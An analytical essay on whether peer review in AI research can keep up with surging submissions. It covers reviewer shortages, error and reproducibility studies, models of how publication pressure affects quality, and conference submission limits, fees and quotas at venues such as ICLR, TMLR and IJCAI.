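Submissions can grow without overloading reviewers if new authors also review. ICML 2026 received about one submission for every three authors, so if each paper needed four reviews and every author took part, each would write about 1.3 reviews. That figure would stay the same if the numbers of papers and authors both doubled.

In *Science Utopia?*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated research and peer review with language models acting as researchers and reviewers. Adding researchers left the workload at 2.07 reviews per active reviewer, close to the baseline of 2.25. Allowing resubmissions without adding researchers raised it to 6.64. But the simulation could not show whether real newcomers make good reviewers, because its reviewer pool grew automatically with the number of submissions.

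At NeurIPS, the number of reviewers has kept up with submissions. The conference had 9,122 submissions and just over 8,000 reviewers in 2021, and 21,575 submissions and 20,518 reviewers in 2025. The number of submissions per area chair stayed at about 13. But NeurIPS's chairs report that recruiting so many people makes it more likely that inexperienced reviewers and area chairs will handle a paper. The field has also taken up new topics with few experts. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, Su and Su write that the supply of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions. This is compatible with the NeurIPS figures, which count every reviewer equally.

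#### The delay before newcomers can review

Beginners often cannot spot common mistakes in an experiment or tell whether a result is new. ICLR's chairs attribute the shortage of qualified reviewers to fast growth, since they expect a field of stable size to have enough for every paper. The table below illustrates the effect of growth in a field where people need three years of experience before they can review well. It assumes that nobody leaves, that every qualified person reviews, and that the field needs 1.3 reviews per author, as ICML did.

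| Yearly growth in authors | Share of authors with at least three years' experience | Reviews per qualified author |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.3 |
| 20% | 58% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 30% | 4.4 |
| 100% | 13% | 10.4 |

Steady growth of 20% a year raises each reviewer's workload, but the workload then levels off. A sudden jump is harder to absorb because newcomers submit papers immediately but don't start reviewing until years later.

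Many newcomers also stop publishing before they could become reviewers. Those who stay need training in how to judge a paper, which takes time from the experienced researchers who already do most of the reviewing.

Experience in one area does not qualify a researcher to review papers in another. After ICLR released its first reviews for 2027, 机器之心 reported on an author whose reviewer admitted to lacking the background to assess the paper. The author appreciated the honesty and blamed the assignment process rather than the reviewer.

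#### Papers without a qualified reviewer

According to the ICLR 2026 chairs, about 20% of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. Around 40% of the papers in this group came from authors with more than one such submission. The chairs also say many of the papers were excellent.

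Papers with no reviewer among their authors need more reviews for each one accepted. If a conference gives every paper four reviews and accepts 30% of papers whose authors include a reviewer and 15% of the others, it needs about 13 reviews per accepted paper in the first group and 27 in the second. Papers in the second group are also more likely to be rejected and resubmitted.

The shortage was larger at ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers several times a year for the main language-processing conferences. *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (ACL Rolling Review, 2026) compares two rounds of submissions.

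| | January 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 | +62% |
| Reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | +23% |
| Area chairs | 1,415 | 1,424 | +1% |
| Submissions per reviewer | 1.2 | 1.6 | +32% |
| Submissions per area chair | 7.4 | 12.0 | +61% |

The service would have needed about 14,000 reviewers in May to keep the January ratio. It assigned more reviews to authors with several submissions, lowered the qualifications for reviewers, and warned that reviews might get worse as a result. Some of the increase was probably seasonal, so a comparison with May 2025 would be better evidence of a trend.

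ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) reports that 38% of the May submissions came from authors with no available publication record, most of whom submitted only one paper. At three reviews each, these papers alone would need more than 19,000 reviews. The prevalence of single submissions in this group contrasts with the letter's description of researchers as "simply too productive".

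Requiring authors to review does not guarantee enough reviewers. Since April 2024, ACL Rolling Review has required at least one author of each paper to volunteer as a reviewer. According to *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle*, reviewers were still in short supply a year later, partly because some large laboratories named the same senior researcher as the volunteer for all their papers.

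People who submit no papers can help fill the gap in reviewing. At CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, they wrote 24.7% of the reviews for 2026, according to CHI's *Insights into the paper track reviewing* (2026). Journals elsewhere find it increasingly hard to recruit reviewers. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites data from a large submission system in which reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Invitations more than doubled over the same period, so the number accepted did not fall, but editors had to ask about twice as many people for each review.

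### Comparing the reviews needed with the reviews available

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) started with an explicit capacity limit. It assigns each action editor, the person who handles a paper's review, at most 12 submissions a year unless they agree to more. With 150 editors and 1,500 reviewers, TMLR calculated that it could handle 150 submissions a month, and said it would temporarily close to new papers if it received more.

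By late 2024, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) was receiving about 150 submissions a month, up from roughly 100 the year before. Cho, Kamath and colleagues (2024) write in the *2024 TMLR Annual Report* that the number of editors had doubled to 418, while the number of reviewers had slipped from 2,098 to 2,026. Since then, the time it takes the journal to receive 500 submissions has fallen from about 60 days to 19. If that pace lasted all year, the journal would need about 800 editors working at their limit.

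The same kind of calculation can test whether reviewing is sustainable in AI as a whole. Let *m* be the number of reviews each submission needs, *Q* the number of competent people willing to review, and *c* the number of careful reviews each can write in a round. The field has enough capacity when

*mN* / (1 − *r*(1 − *a*)) ≤ *Qc*.

With 10,000 new papers a round, an acceptance rate of 25% and 80% of rejected papers resubmitted, total submissions level off at 25,000 a round. At four reviews per submission, the field needs 100,000 reviews a round, which takes 20,000 competent reviewers if each can write five careful reviews. For reviewing to remain sustainable, the number of careful reviews that competent reviewers can write has to grow at least as fast as the number needed.

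The result is sensitive to *c*. For ACL Rolling Review, where the number of submissions is already known, the calculation below assumes that each paper gets three reviews and that every reviewer is competent.

| Round | Reviews needed | Available at four per reviewer | Available at five per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 31,554 | 34,532 | 43,165 |
| May 2026 | 51,261 | 42,544 | 53,180 |

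The service had enough reviewers in January even at four reviews each, but in May it had enough only if everyone wrote five. If a fifth of the May reviewers were not competent to judge the papers they were assigned, the service would have been almost 9,000 reviews short even at five each.

Conferences can also reduce *m*, as ICLR did when it asked for three reviews per paper in 2027. Keeping the 2026 number of reviews per paper would have taken about 33,000 more reviews, or 50 years of full-time work at three hours per review. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the extra reviews would have raised the share of accepted papers that truly belonged in the top 32% from 58.5% to only 60.8%. A modest cut in reviews may therefore be a reasonable way to save time, if the remaining reviewers know the subject.

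The test has to hold within each research area, because extra experts in learning theory cannot make up for a shortage in robotics. To apply it, conferences would need to publish the number of qualified reviewers in each area and the hours they spend on each review. Conferences could estimate how many reviews a person can write carefully by randomly assigning some reviewers fewer papers and checking whether those reviewers find more of the errors that experts have identified in the papers.

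## Whether pressure to publish lowers the quality of research

Reviewers who are short of time miss more mistakes, but authors make those mistakes in the first place, and many critics blame publication pressure. They make four main arguments:

- Researchers who write more papers have less time to check each one.
- Universities favour people who publish a lot, so careless methods that produce more papers spread from one research group to the next.
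- Authors under pressure choose safe projects that are likely to give a small improvement before the next deadline.
- So many papers come out that readers overlook new ideas.

Hasty checks and careless methods would make published results less reliable. Safe projects and overlooked ideas would slow progress even if every paper were correct. Each argument has several steps, so evidence for the last one, such as a rise in errors, does not prove that pressure to publish was the cause.

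### Less time for each paper

Haste can lower quality only if pressure makes people work on more papers and the extra papers cut into the time for checking. In AI, output per author under fractional counting hardly changed up to 2025, so the average author had about as much time as before for each paper's worth of work. But computer scientists who posted preprints in both 2021 and 2025 raised their output by 41%. If their hours stayed the same, they had 29% less time per paper, though AI tools may have saved them that much on writing and coding. Nobody seems to have recorded how long they spend checking.

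There is better evidence that published papers contain more errors than before. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to look for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text, in 2,500 randomly chosen papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. A second pass removed false alarms and marked any mistake that could change a result or mislead a typical reader.

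| Venue | Mistakes per paper, earliest years | Mistakes per paper, 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 55% |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 27% |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–2023) | 5.5 | 10% |

Most of the mistakes were minor, but 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers had at least one that the checker marked as potentially substantive.

The team reviewed 316 of the checker's findings by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If real mistakes are as hard to find as planted ones, the real number is roughly the number found, times 0.83, divided by 0.60. The checker found an overall average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, so the real average would be about 6.5.

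Newer papers may have longer appendices, with more room for mistakes, but the increase remained when the team checked only the first ten pages of NeurIPS papers. The checker could also be better at finding mistakes in recent papers, but to explain the whole rise at NeurIPS, it would have to catch, say, 70% of the mistakes in 2025 papers and only 45% in 2021 papers. A difference that large seems unlikely, so mistakes probably increased.

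Bianchi and colleagues mention publication pressure and rushed deadlines as likely reasons, but did not test either. TMLR has no deadlines, yet its 2025 papers had about as many mistakes as those at the two conferences. That is some evidence against deadlines as the main cause, though people who publish in TMLR compete for the same jobs as everyone else and so may face the same pressure to publish. A more direct test would run the checker on one person's papers from busy and quiet years. If haste causes mistakes, the papers from busy years should contain more of them.

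### What reproduction attempts have found

A paper can contain several mistakes and still reach the right conclusion, so it also helps to know whether other people can get the same results.

The largest attempt to reproduce AI papers was a 19-day event in the summer of 2026, organised by the AI company Hugging Face. According to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from ICML 2026. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced fully. At least one claim was false or in dispute in 23% of the papers. The confirmed problems included a flawed theorem and a program that did not use the paper's formula.

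Hugging Face let participants pick their own papers, so the 23% is not an error rate for the conference. Different teams also got conflicting results for 242 papers, and some of the supposed refutations were wrong. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* that the running times in one of them were in different units.

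Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave four AI agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with any released code and data, and asked each agent to reproduce one central result per paper. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers that came with code, data and a trained model. The best rate was 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% when it also had to write the code.

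These rates depend on the agents as much as on the papers. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most agents stopped early. In an older project that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, a researcher reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code.

Dong and colleagues' own study suggests that a failed attempt to reproduce a result can be misleading. They checked 133 tables and figures in 36 papers accepted by a small conference, STAI-X 2026. Their agent failed to reproduce 85 of them, but classified 68 of those failures as giving no reason to request a correction, for example because the data were private or the full experiment would take too long to run. It also found problems in three of the 48 results it did reproduce. Counting every failure as a fault would give a rate of 64%, but the agent flagged only 15% of the results as needing clarification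 or repair. Human reviewers eventually raised 20 issues about ten papers with their authors, and later closed them all.

AI checkers may also miss the faults that haste is most likely to cause. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information. A hurried author may leave out a detail or skip a control experiment, and a checker that struggles to notice missing information could easily overlook that.

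None of these reproduction studies covers enough years to reveal a trend, and none compares authors under different amounts of pressure. The best long-term data point to an improvement. Coakley and colleagues used language models to analyze 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, while the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. The improvement began before NeurIPS introduced the first reproducibility checklist in 2019.

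They estimate that the proportion of papers other people could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. This estimate is much weaker than the data on sharing, because it assumes fixed success rates from an earlier study of just 22 papers: six out of seven with code and data, and five out of 15 with data alone. Reproducibility also doesn't guarantee sound research, since rerunning an author's code can reproduce an unfair comparison exactly. Still, authors now share much more of their code and data, even though preparing code for release takes time, and this counts against the claim that growth has lowered standards across the board.

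### How careless methods could spread without cheating

Poor methods can spread even if nobody cheats or cuts corners on purpose. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, demonstrated this with a simulation of 100 labs. Each lab has a level of effort *e* between 1 and 100, which represents how rigorous its methods are, and all of them start at 75. The basic version repeats these steps a million times:

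1. Each lab may start a study, with probability *h* = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. Careful labs start fewer studies because each takes longer.
2. The lab tests a new hypothesis, which has a 10% chance of being true. If it is true, the lab gets a positive result with probability *W* = 0.8. If it is false, the lab still gets a positive result with probability *α* = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*).
3. The lab publishes every positive result and no negative ones, and gets the same credit for each paper.
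4. The oldest of ten randomly chosen labs closes. A new lab replaces it and copies the methods of whichever lab has the most credit among another random ten. Occasionally the copy has slightly more or less effort than the original.

The chance that a study leads to a paper is 0.1*W* + 0.9*α*. Multiplying this by *h* gives a lab's output:

| Effort | Chance of a positive result when the hypothesis is false | Papers per 100 steps | True findings among them | Share of papers that are false |
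|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 19.9 | 6.1 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68.0 | 8.0 | 88% |

*Calculated from the model's formulas.*

In the simulation, a lab with an effort of 15 published two and a half times as many papers as one with an effort of 75, so new labs were more likely to copy it. It also made slightly more true discoveries because it ran more studies, but these were mixed in with many more false ones. Effort fell sharply as the simulation ran, and by the end most published findings were false.

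Smaldino and McElreath then let labs repeat each other's studies. A replication earned half as much credit as a new finding, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit the finding had earned. Effort still eventually fell to its minimum, even when half of all studies were replications. With enough replication, careful labs could do better on average, but a few careless labs always avoided being caught and ended up with the most credit. New labs copy the most successful ones, so low effort still spread.

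As evidence from real science, they collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. From 1960 to 2011, the average power to detect small effects in the social and behavioural sciences was only 0.24, with no sign of improvement. This supports the idea that poor methods persist despite repeated warnings, but it does not confirm the decline that the model predicts, because power stayed about the same.

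Some of the model's assumptions fit AI quite well. Some employers count papers, positive results are easier to publish, and careless methods can produce more positive results. Suppose a useless new technique has a 5% chance of beating the old one by luck in a single test. A researcher who tries ten variants and reports only the best has a 40% chance of finding an apparent improvement.

Other assumptions fit less well. If half of all hypotheses were true instead of a tenth, labs with an effort of 15 would publish only 1.4 times as many papers as those with an effort of 75, so selection for carelessness would be weaker. *The natural selection of good science* (2020) adapts the model to include how labs choose their hypotheses, and changes how effort affects both true and false findings. AI researchers can also often download a method and try it, and they have little reason to keep using one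 that does not work. In 2026 NeurIPS gave reproducibility studies an official track (NeurIPS, *MLRC 2026*), which makes replication more rewarding than before.

*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* argues that when flawed papers win recognition, they encourage others to do less rigorous research. One of its examples is a privacy paper that won an award at ICML 2022 and that other researchers publicly disputed. Shaw and colleagues worry that new PhDs in software engineering may come to believe that good science means producing many small, separate results.

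The model shows that this process is logically possible, but there is no direct evidence that it has happened in AI. Researchers could test this by tracing which doctoral students went on to lead their own groups. If the process has happened, groups with high output and many errors should have produced more future professors than careful groups did, and those professors should make similar errors.

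### Safe projects and small gains

Suppose a researcher can spend a year on one ambitious project or four small ones, and each project has a 30% chance of producing an accepted paper. On average, the four small projects produce 1.2 accepted papers in total and the ambitious one produces 0.3. If the ambitious paper would be worth ten small ones to the field, the ambitious project has the higher expected value (3 compared with 1.2), but a researcher whose employer counts papers should choose the small ones.

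In AI, a small project often means a slight improvement on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing methods. Complaints about such work are older than the present boom. VentureBeat's *Why a slow movement for machine learning could be a good thing* (2020) reports on a 2018 paper by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, who described troubling trends in how machine learning researchers write up their work. One was that authors credited a new design for gains that came from careful tuning of the settings. Readers learn little from such an improvement, even if it is real.

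In 2020 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, blamed "publish or perish" for putting speed ahead of depth and quality, according to the technology news site Synced (2020). Bengio, who was then on the boards of both NeurIPS and ICLR, asked in *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning* whether the field should replace the whole system instead of making small changes. He thought that authors were rushing to submit papers before deadlines without checking them properly.

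Bengio, Lipton and Steinhardt knew the field well, but their opinions cannot establish that quality has fallen or that pressure to publish is the reason. Their complaints also predate the tools and most of the submissions that people now blame for lower quality.

One step in this argument, that evaluators discourage novelty, has experimental support. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a study that randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that highly novel proposals got lower scores. Random assignment makes it unlikely that these proposals went to harsher evaluators. But the study covered proposals, not finished papers, and evaluators might dislike unfamiliar ideas even in a field without publication pressure.

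Few studies have directly measured novelty in AI research. The fall in clear-accept ratings at ICLR between 2023 and 2025 could mean that fewer papers were outstanding, or that reviewers had become harder to impress.

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), an essay on handing research over to AI agents, predicts a flood of papers that are correct but unexciting. Pursuing a dull idea used to take six months, so few people bothered, but it may soon take a weekend. The essay gives no data for this prediction, and faster research could also encourage ambitious work, because a researcher has time to fail at several ambitious projects if each takes two months instead of a year.

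Small results also need to be combined into larger theories, and Shaw and colleagues say researchers are too busy writing papers to do this. They report that the main software engineering journals published over 600 papers in 2025, while *ACM Computing Surveys*, which publishes overviews, had five on software engineering and seven more that were arguably related. These figures fit their explanation, but without figures for earlier years, they do not show whether overviews have become rarer.

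Researchers who write modest papers also have a reason to exaggerate. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* examined 17 million papers published since 2000 in 23 fields and found that papers had become harder to read over time and exaggerated their importance more. It concluded that incentives to publish have harmed quality. However, the numbers of papers and authors and the use of hype all rose over the same period, and a shared upward trend does not identify the cause. Readability and hype are also only indirect signs of research quality.

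### New ideas in a crowded field

Even excellent papers do little good if nobody notices them. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) give two reasons why papers may be overlooked more often in large fields. Readers with too many papers to read judge new work by how it relates to famous work, which puts unfamiliar ideas at a disadvantage. New ideas also compete with each other for attention, which may keep any of them from gaining enough followers to spread through the field.

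They tested this on 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, including AI. One of their measures is disruption. A paper is disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the older work it built on. If later papers usually cite both, the paper has developed existing ideas.

| Papers published in the field that year | Share of papers that are disruptive | Share of papers in the top 5% for disruption |
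|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

Citations also became more concentrated. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it produced 100,000. The share going to the least-cited half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%.

Fields get older as they grow, so age could explain some of the apparent effect of size. Chu and Evans compared each year's list of the 50 most-cited papers with the next year's. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000, or roughly 0.25 more for each tenfold increase in size. But *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* reports a rise of only 0.09 after adjusting for subject and year, about the same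 as the effect of 15 years of ageing. Field size therefore seems to matter, but perhaps only a third as much as the simple comparison suggests.

Chu and Evans also followed individual authors in electrical engineering. When the field was ten times larger, citations by the same author were about two percentage points more likely to go to the top 1% of papers. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes only from new researchers with different habits, but they say they cannot rule out other causes. Another weakness is that the disruption measure makes papers with longer reference lists look less disruptive, because later papers are more likely to cite something on those lists.

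AI does not fit this theory neatly. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about the study, finds the theory very plausible but notes that deep learning spread quickly. The post suggests that individual researchers and small labs could easily test deep learning for themselves. Researchers in a crowded field may therefore notice ideas with an obvious practical benefit but miss a new theory that takes weeks to understand.

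This argument depends on the total number of papers, whatever caused it to grow. In AI, most of the growth up to 2025 came from an increase in the number of authors, so new ideas could get lost even if no individual felt more pressure or wrote more papers than before.

### Productive researchers and highly cited papers

If writing many papers made each one worse, the most productive researchers might do the weakest work. In *How Many Is Too Many?*, Larivière and Costas (2016) used journal articles by 28 million researchers from 1980 to 2013 to calculate what share of each person's articles were among the 1% most cited in their subject and year.

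Among researchers who first published between 1981 and 1985, those with more papers had a higher share of top papers in all four broad areas. In medicine and the life sciences, the share was generally below 1% for people with fewer than ten papers, and between 2% and 3% for those with more than 200. Among researchers who started between 2009 and 2013, the same pattern held in the natural sciences. In the other areas, the share rose with the number of papers but fell among the most prolific researchers. Larivière and Costas suggest that younger researchers without permanent jobs may feel unable to be selective about what they publish, which would fit the argument that pressure lowers quality.

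The results for older researchers are good evidence against the idea that prolific people generally produce work nobody wants. But citations measure attention rather than correctness. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) cites a check of 100 highly cited papers that applied machine learning to medical images. About 30% of them reported inconsistent performance figures.

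Talent and funding may also help the same people both publish more and win more citations. Suppose 3% of an able researcher's papers would be highly cited if she wrote 50, but 2% if she wrote 200. Less able researchers write ten papers each, and 0.5% of those are highly cited. If she writes 200, comparing her with them makes high output seem to raise the share of papers that are highly cited, even though it lowered hers. The study also leaves out conference papers, so it is weak evidence about AI.

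Fanelli and Larivière found that output per researcher was flat and inferred that fears that pressure to publish is flooding the literature are exaggerated. Their data contradict the claim that scientists in general are each writing more and more papers, and are hard to reconcile with Smaldino and McElreath's model, in which labs publish more as their effort falls. But that model describes whole labs, not individual researchers, and papers per professor in AI doubled, though larger groups may be the reason.

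Quality can also fall while output stays the same. A researcher who writes two papers a year may respond to pressure by picking safer topics, exaggerating the results or leaving out a test that might undermine them. If researchers spend more of the year revising rejected papers, they have less time to check new ones.

### Isolating the effect of pressure

The best way to test whether pressure lowers quality would be to study what happens when the rules change. Larivière and Costas cite an Australian example in which a funding formula rewarded universities for the number of publications, wherever they appeared. Researchers then published more in journals with high acceptance rates and lower impact. This suggests that researchers respond to such rules, but an article in a less prestigious journal can be just as correct as any other.

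In AI, researchers could study Chinese departments that stopped requiring a paper for a doctorate. Tsinghua extended the change gradually, so for a time some departments had dropped the requirement and others had not. If mistakes per paper fell from 5.5 to 5.4 in departments that dropped it and rose from 5.5 to 6.0 in those that kept it, the estimated effect of dropping it would be 0.6 fewer mistakes per paper (−0.1 minus 0.5). Anything that affected all the departments equally, such as better AI tools, would cancel out.

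Researchers comparing departments that dropped a publication requirement with departments that kept it would first have to check that the pressure fell, because many supervisors still expect a paper when the university does not. They would also have to check that quality in the two groups had followed the same trend before the change, since departments that already valued careful work might drop the requirement first. The people judging the papers should not know which department each one came from, and should assess reproducibility and novelty as well as mistakes.

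Weaker students might also stop publishing once they no longer had to, which would raise the average quality of papers even if nobody worked more carefully. Comparing dissertations would avoid this problem, because every doctoral graduate has to write one under either rule. The same approach would work for universities that stop paying professors a bonus for each paper, but the comparison would have to include professors' unpublished projects.

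Such a study would need about 2,000 dissertations, 500 from each group before the change and 500 from each after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a mistake per dissertation. This assumes that the number of mistakes varies as much between dissertations as between papers, for which Bianchi and colleagues' figures imply a standard deviation of about 2. The study would need more dissertations if those from the same department tend to have similar numbers of mistakes. They should also come from many departments, so that one unusual supervisor or research area could not determine the result.

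## Submission limits and changes in how researchers are judged

In 2025 and 2026, many conference organisers limited how many papers one person could submit, charged for extra papers, or required more reviewing in return. They acted without waiting for proof that pressure to publish had caused the surge in papers. The rules address the shortage of reviewers, but they do not change how much a paper counts on a CV, which depends on the people who hire, promote and fund researchers.

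### Limits on the number of papers

ICLR 2027 limited each author to 20 submissions, only one of which could have no qualified reviewer among its authors. To qualify, a person needed one accepted paper at a venue on ICLR's list, which covered the main conferences in machine learning, computer vision, language processing and robotics. The list left out KDD and COLT, so a data mining researcher with ten KDD papers and no others did not qualify. ICLR warned authors who were over either limit when they submitted their abstracts. If they were still over it at the full-paper deadline, ICLR chose the excess papers at random and rejected them.

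ICLR's chairs said they set the 20-paper limit to stop people from flooding the conference with low-quality papers and to stop qualified researchers from lending their names to newcomers on a large scale. They did not consider 20 a reasonable number of submissions, and found it hard to imagine how one person could contribute meaningfully to so many. They avoided a lower limit because, at short notice, it could have hurt students in large groups.

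Other venues have set different limits. *Accept More, Reject Less* by Li, Song and Zhang (2025) lists KDD, AAAI and IJCAI among the conferences that strictly enforced limits in 2025. According to Shah, CVPR allowed 25 papers per author in 2026. The database conference VLDB now allows 12 a year, with at most two a month. ICDE, another database conference, allows five across its two submission rounds for 2027 and makes authors wait a year before resubmitting a rejected paper.

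Each limit applies to one venue, so a researcher with 30 papers can send 20 to ICLR and 10 to CVPR. That spreads the reviewing across venues without reducing it. A limit is more useful if authors hold back their weakest papers. Shah cites some evidence that authors are good at ranking their own work, although co-authors sometimes disagree about which of their joint papers is best.

How a conference removes excess papers affects how many it rejects. If two professors are each one paper over the limit and have written one paper together, rejecting that paper brings both within the limit. A conference that rejects papers in order of submission number, as several did in 2025, may reject two papers instead. Li, Song and Zhang tested a more careful method on 11 years of ICLR data and found it could avoid up to 19% of such rejections.

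Submission limits can also hurt students. If a professor is over the limit, a student whose only paper is with that professor may have no submission left, while a student with five papers loses at most one. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* proves that choosing which papers to reject is computationally hard if the goal is to be as fair as possible to the worst-off author, but easy if the goal is to be as fair as possible on average. In its case studies, the proposed method was fairer than the one CVPR used in 2025.

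### A quota that depends on the number of authors

A fixed limit treats a solo paper and a paper with nine authors alike, although nine people who write one paper together need only one set of reviews. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* instead give each author a yearly budget, using a formula by Shah. The budget is 2, and a paper with *a* authors costs each of them 1/*H*ₐ, where

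*H*ₐ = 1 + 1/2ᵖ + 1/3ᵖ + … + 1/*a*ᵖ.

TMLR wants people whose papers all have nine authors to be able to submit nine a year. Nine papers must therefore use up the budget of 2, which requires *H*₉ = 4.5 and makes *p* about 0.539. For a paper with five authors,

*H*₅ = 1 + 0.688 + 0.553 + 0.474 + 0.420 = 3.135.

Each paper counts as 1/3.135, or 0.319, toward each author's annual allowance. Six such papers total 1.91 and a seventh would exceed the allowance, so the limit is six a year. Reviewers and editors have twice the allowance.

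| Authors on each paper | Cost to each author | Papers a year | Papers a year for reviewers and editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 | 12 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 14 | 28 |

*Calculated from TMLR's parameters.*

Sole authors face the tightest limit. Heads of large groups may also run out of budget, and their students then cannot submit joint papers with them, because every author needs enough budget left. Papers that an editor rejects without review also use up budget, which gives authors a reason not to submit unfinished work. TMLR threatens lifetime bans for people who create duplicate accounts to get around the quota.

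An author can also get more out of the budget by adding names to papers. The table below applies Shah's formula for sharing credit among co-authors to someone who would otherwise write two solo papers and earn two units of credit.

| Quota rule, with a budget of 2 | Five-author papers a year | Lead author's total credit |
|---|---|---|
| Every paper costs 1 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Shah's formula with *p* = 1 | 4 | 1.8 |
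| TMLR's version, with *p* = 0.539 | 6 | 2.6 |
| A paper with *a* authors costs 1/*a* | 10 | 4.4 |

Shah proves that adding names cannot raise a lead author's total above two when *p* is 1. TMLR chose a lower *p*, which is more generous to real collaborations but makes it worthwhile to pad author lists.

Each paper also counts toward the added authors' own submission limits, though. Two researchers who write alone can submit four papers a year between them, but only three if they put both names on every paper. Padding the author list therefore works best with people who had no plans to submit to TMLR themselves.

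### How much ICLR's limits could reduce submissions

At most about 120 people submitted more than 20 papers to ICLR 2026. If they averaged 25 each, as in the earlier estimate, a limit of 20 would have removed at most 600 papers, or 3% of submissions. It would have removed fewer if students had submitted anyway without listing their professor as an author.

The limit for newcomers affects more papers. At ICLR 2026, about 1,560 submissions had no reviewer among their authors and at least one author with another such paper. If each of those authors had two such papers, a limit of one would have removed half of the 1,560, or 4% of all submissions. If each had three, the figure would have been about 5%. The chairs expected many more papers of this kind in 2027, so the effect may have been larger that year.

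The two limits together would have cut the 2026 total by roughly 7% or 8%, but the number of papers under review more than doubled the following year. Neither limit affects a newcomer with a single paper, and most of the growth in AI papers up to 2025 came from new authors. ACL Rolling Review considered allowing each newcomer one free submission but decided this would be unsustainable, since most newcomers submit only one paper anyway.

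Submissions to ICLR might have risen even more without the limits, so the jump does not prove that the limits failed. ICLR plans to announce its decisions in December 2026 and then reveal who wrote each submission, including rejected ones. Its chairs have promised to share data on how the new rules worked.

The author names will make two checks possible. If far more people have exactly 20 papers than had 19 or 21 in earlier years, the limit probably held them back. If newcomers with several papers often added a senior co-author from another institution whom they had never worked with, some of those co-authors may have been listed without contributing.

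### A fee for additional papers

IJCAI charged a fee instead of blocking extra submissions. Under its *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), each submission to the 2026 conference cost $100. A paper was exempt if none of its authors was on another submission. IJCAI spent the proceeds on registration discounts for its reviewers.

The fee probably has little effect on an author's decision to resubmit. In the earlier example, an author values an accepted paper at 100 days of work and needs two days to resubmit a rejected one. If a day's work is worth $200, the fee is equivalent to another half day of work, which raises the chance of acceptance needed to make resubmitting worthwhile from 2% to 2.5%. The fee would have to be $400 to cover the two days that reviewers spend on the paper.

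A well-funded laboratory can easily pay $1,000 for ten submissions, but $100 is a lot for a student without a grant in a poor country. A student who submits only one paper also has to pay if the supervisor is an author on another submission. The student could avoid the fee by leaving the supervisor's name off the paper, but that is fair only if the supervisor did not contribute.

### Requiring authors to review

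Conferences impose reviewing duties to increase the supply of reviews in step with demand. At ICML 2026, authors had to nominate a qualified reviewer for each paper, and anyone with four or more papers had to review or help run the conference, unless they qualified for an exemption. ICML aimed to assign each reviewer five or six papers. It asked that reviewers have at least as much research experience as a second-year graduate student and at least two published papers as a main author, and it encouraged first-time reviewers to find a mentor.

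Required reviewing does not always rise with the number of submissions. Under ICLR 2027's rule, one qualified person who co-authored 20 papers with newcomers would have to write only six reviews, although the papers would need 60, at three per paper. People who had submitted fewer papers would have to write the other 54.

ACL Rolling Review has linked submitting papers more closely to reviewing them. In *Changes to reviewing workload requirement starting from February cycle* (2025), it asked people who had volunteered on behalf of several submissions to do four reviews per submission, up to 16. It also let authors nominate an experienced colleague who was not a co-author to review. It said its original reviewing requirement had greatly enlarged the pool of reviewers, but not by enough.

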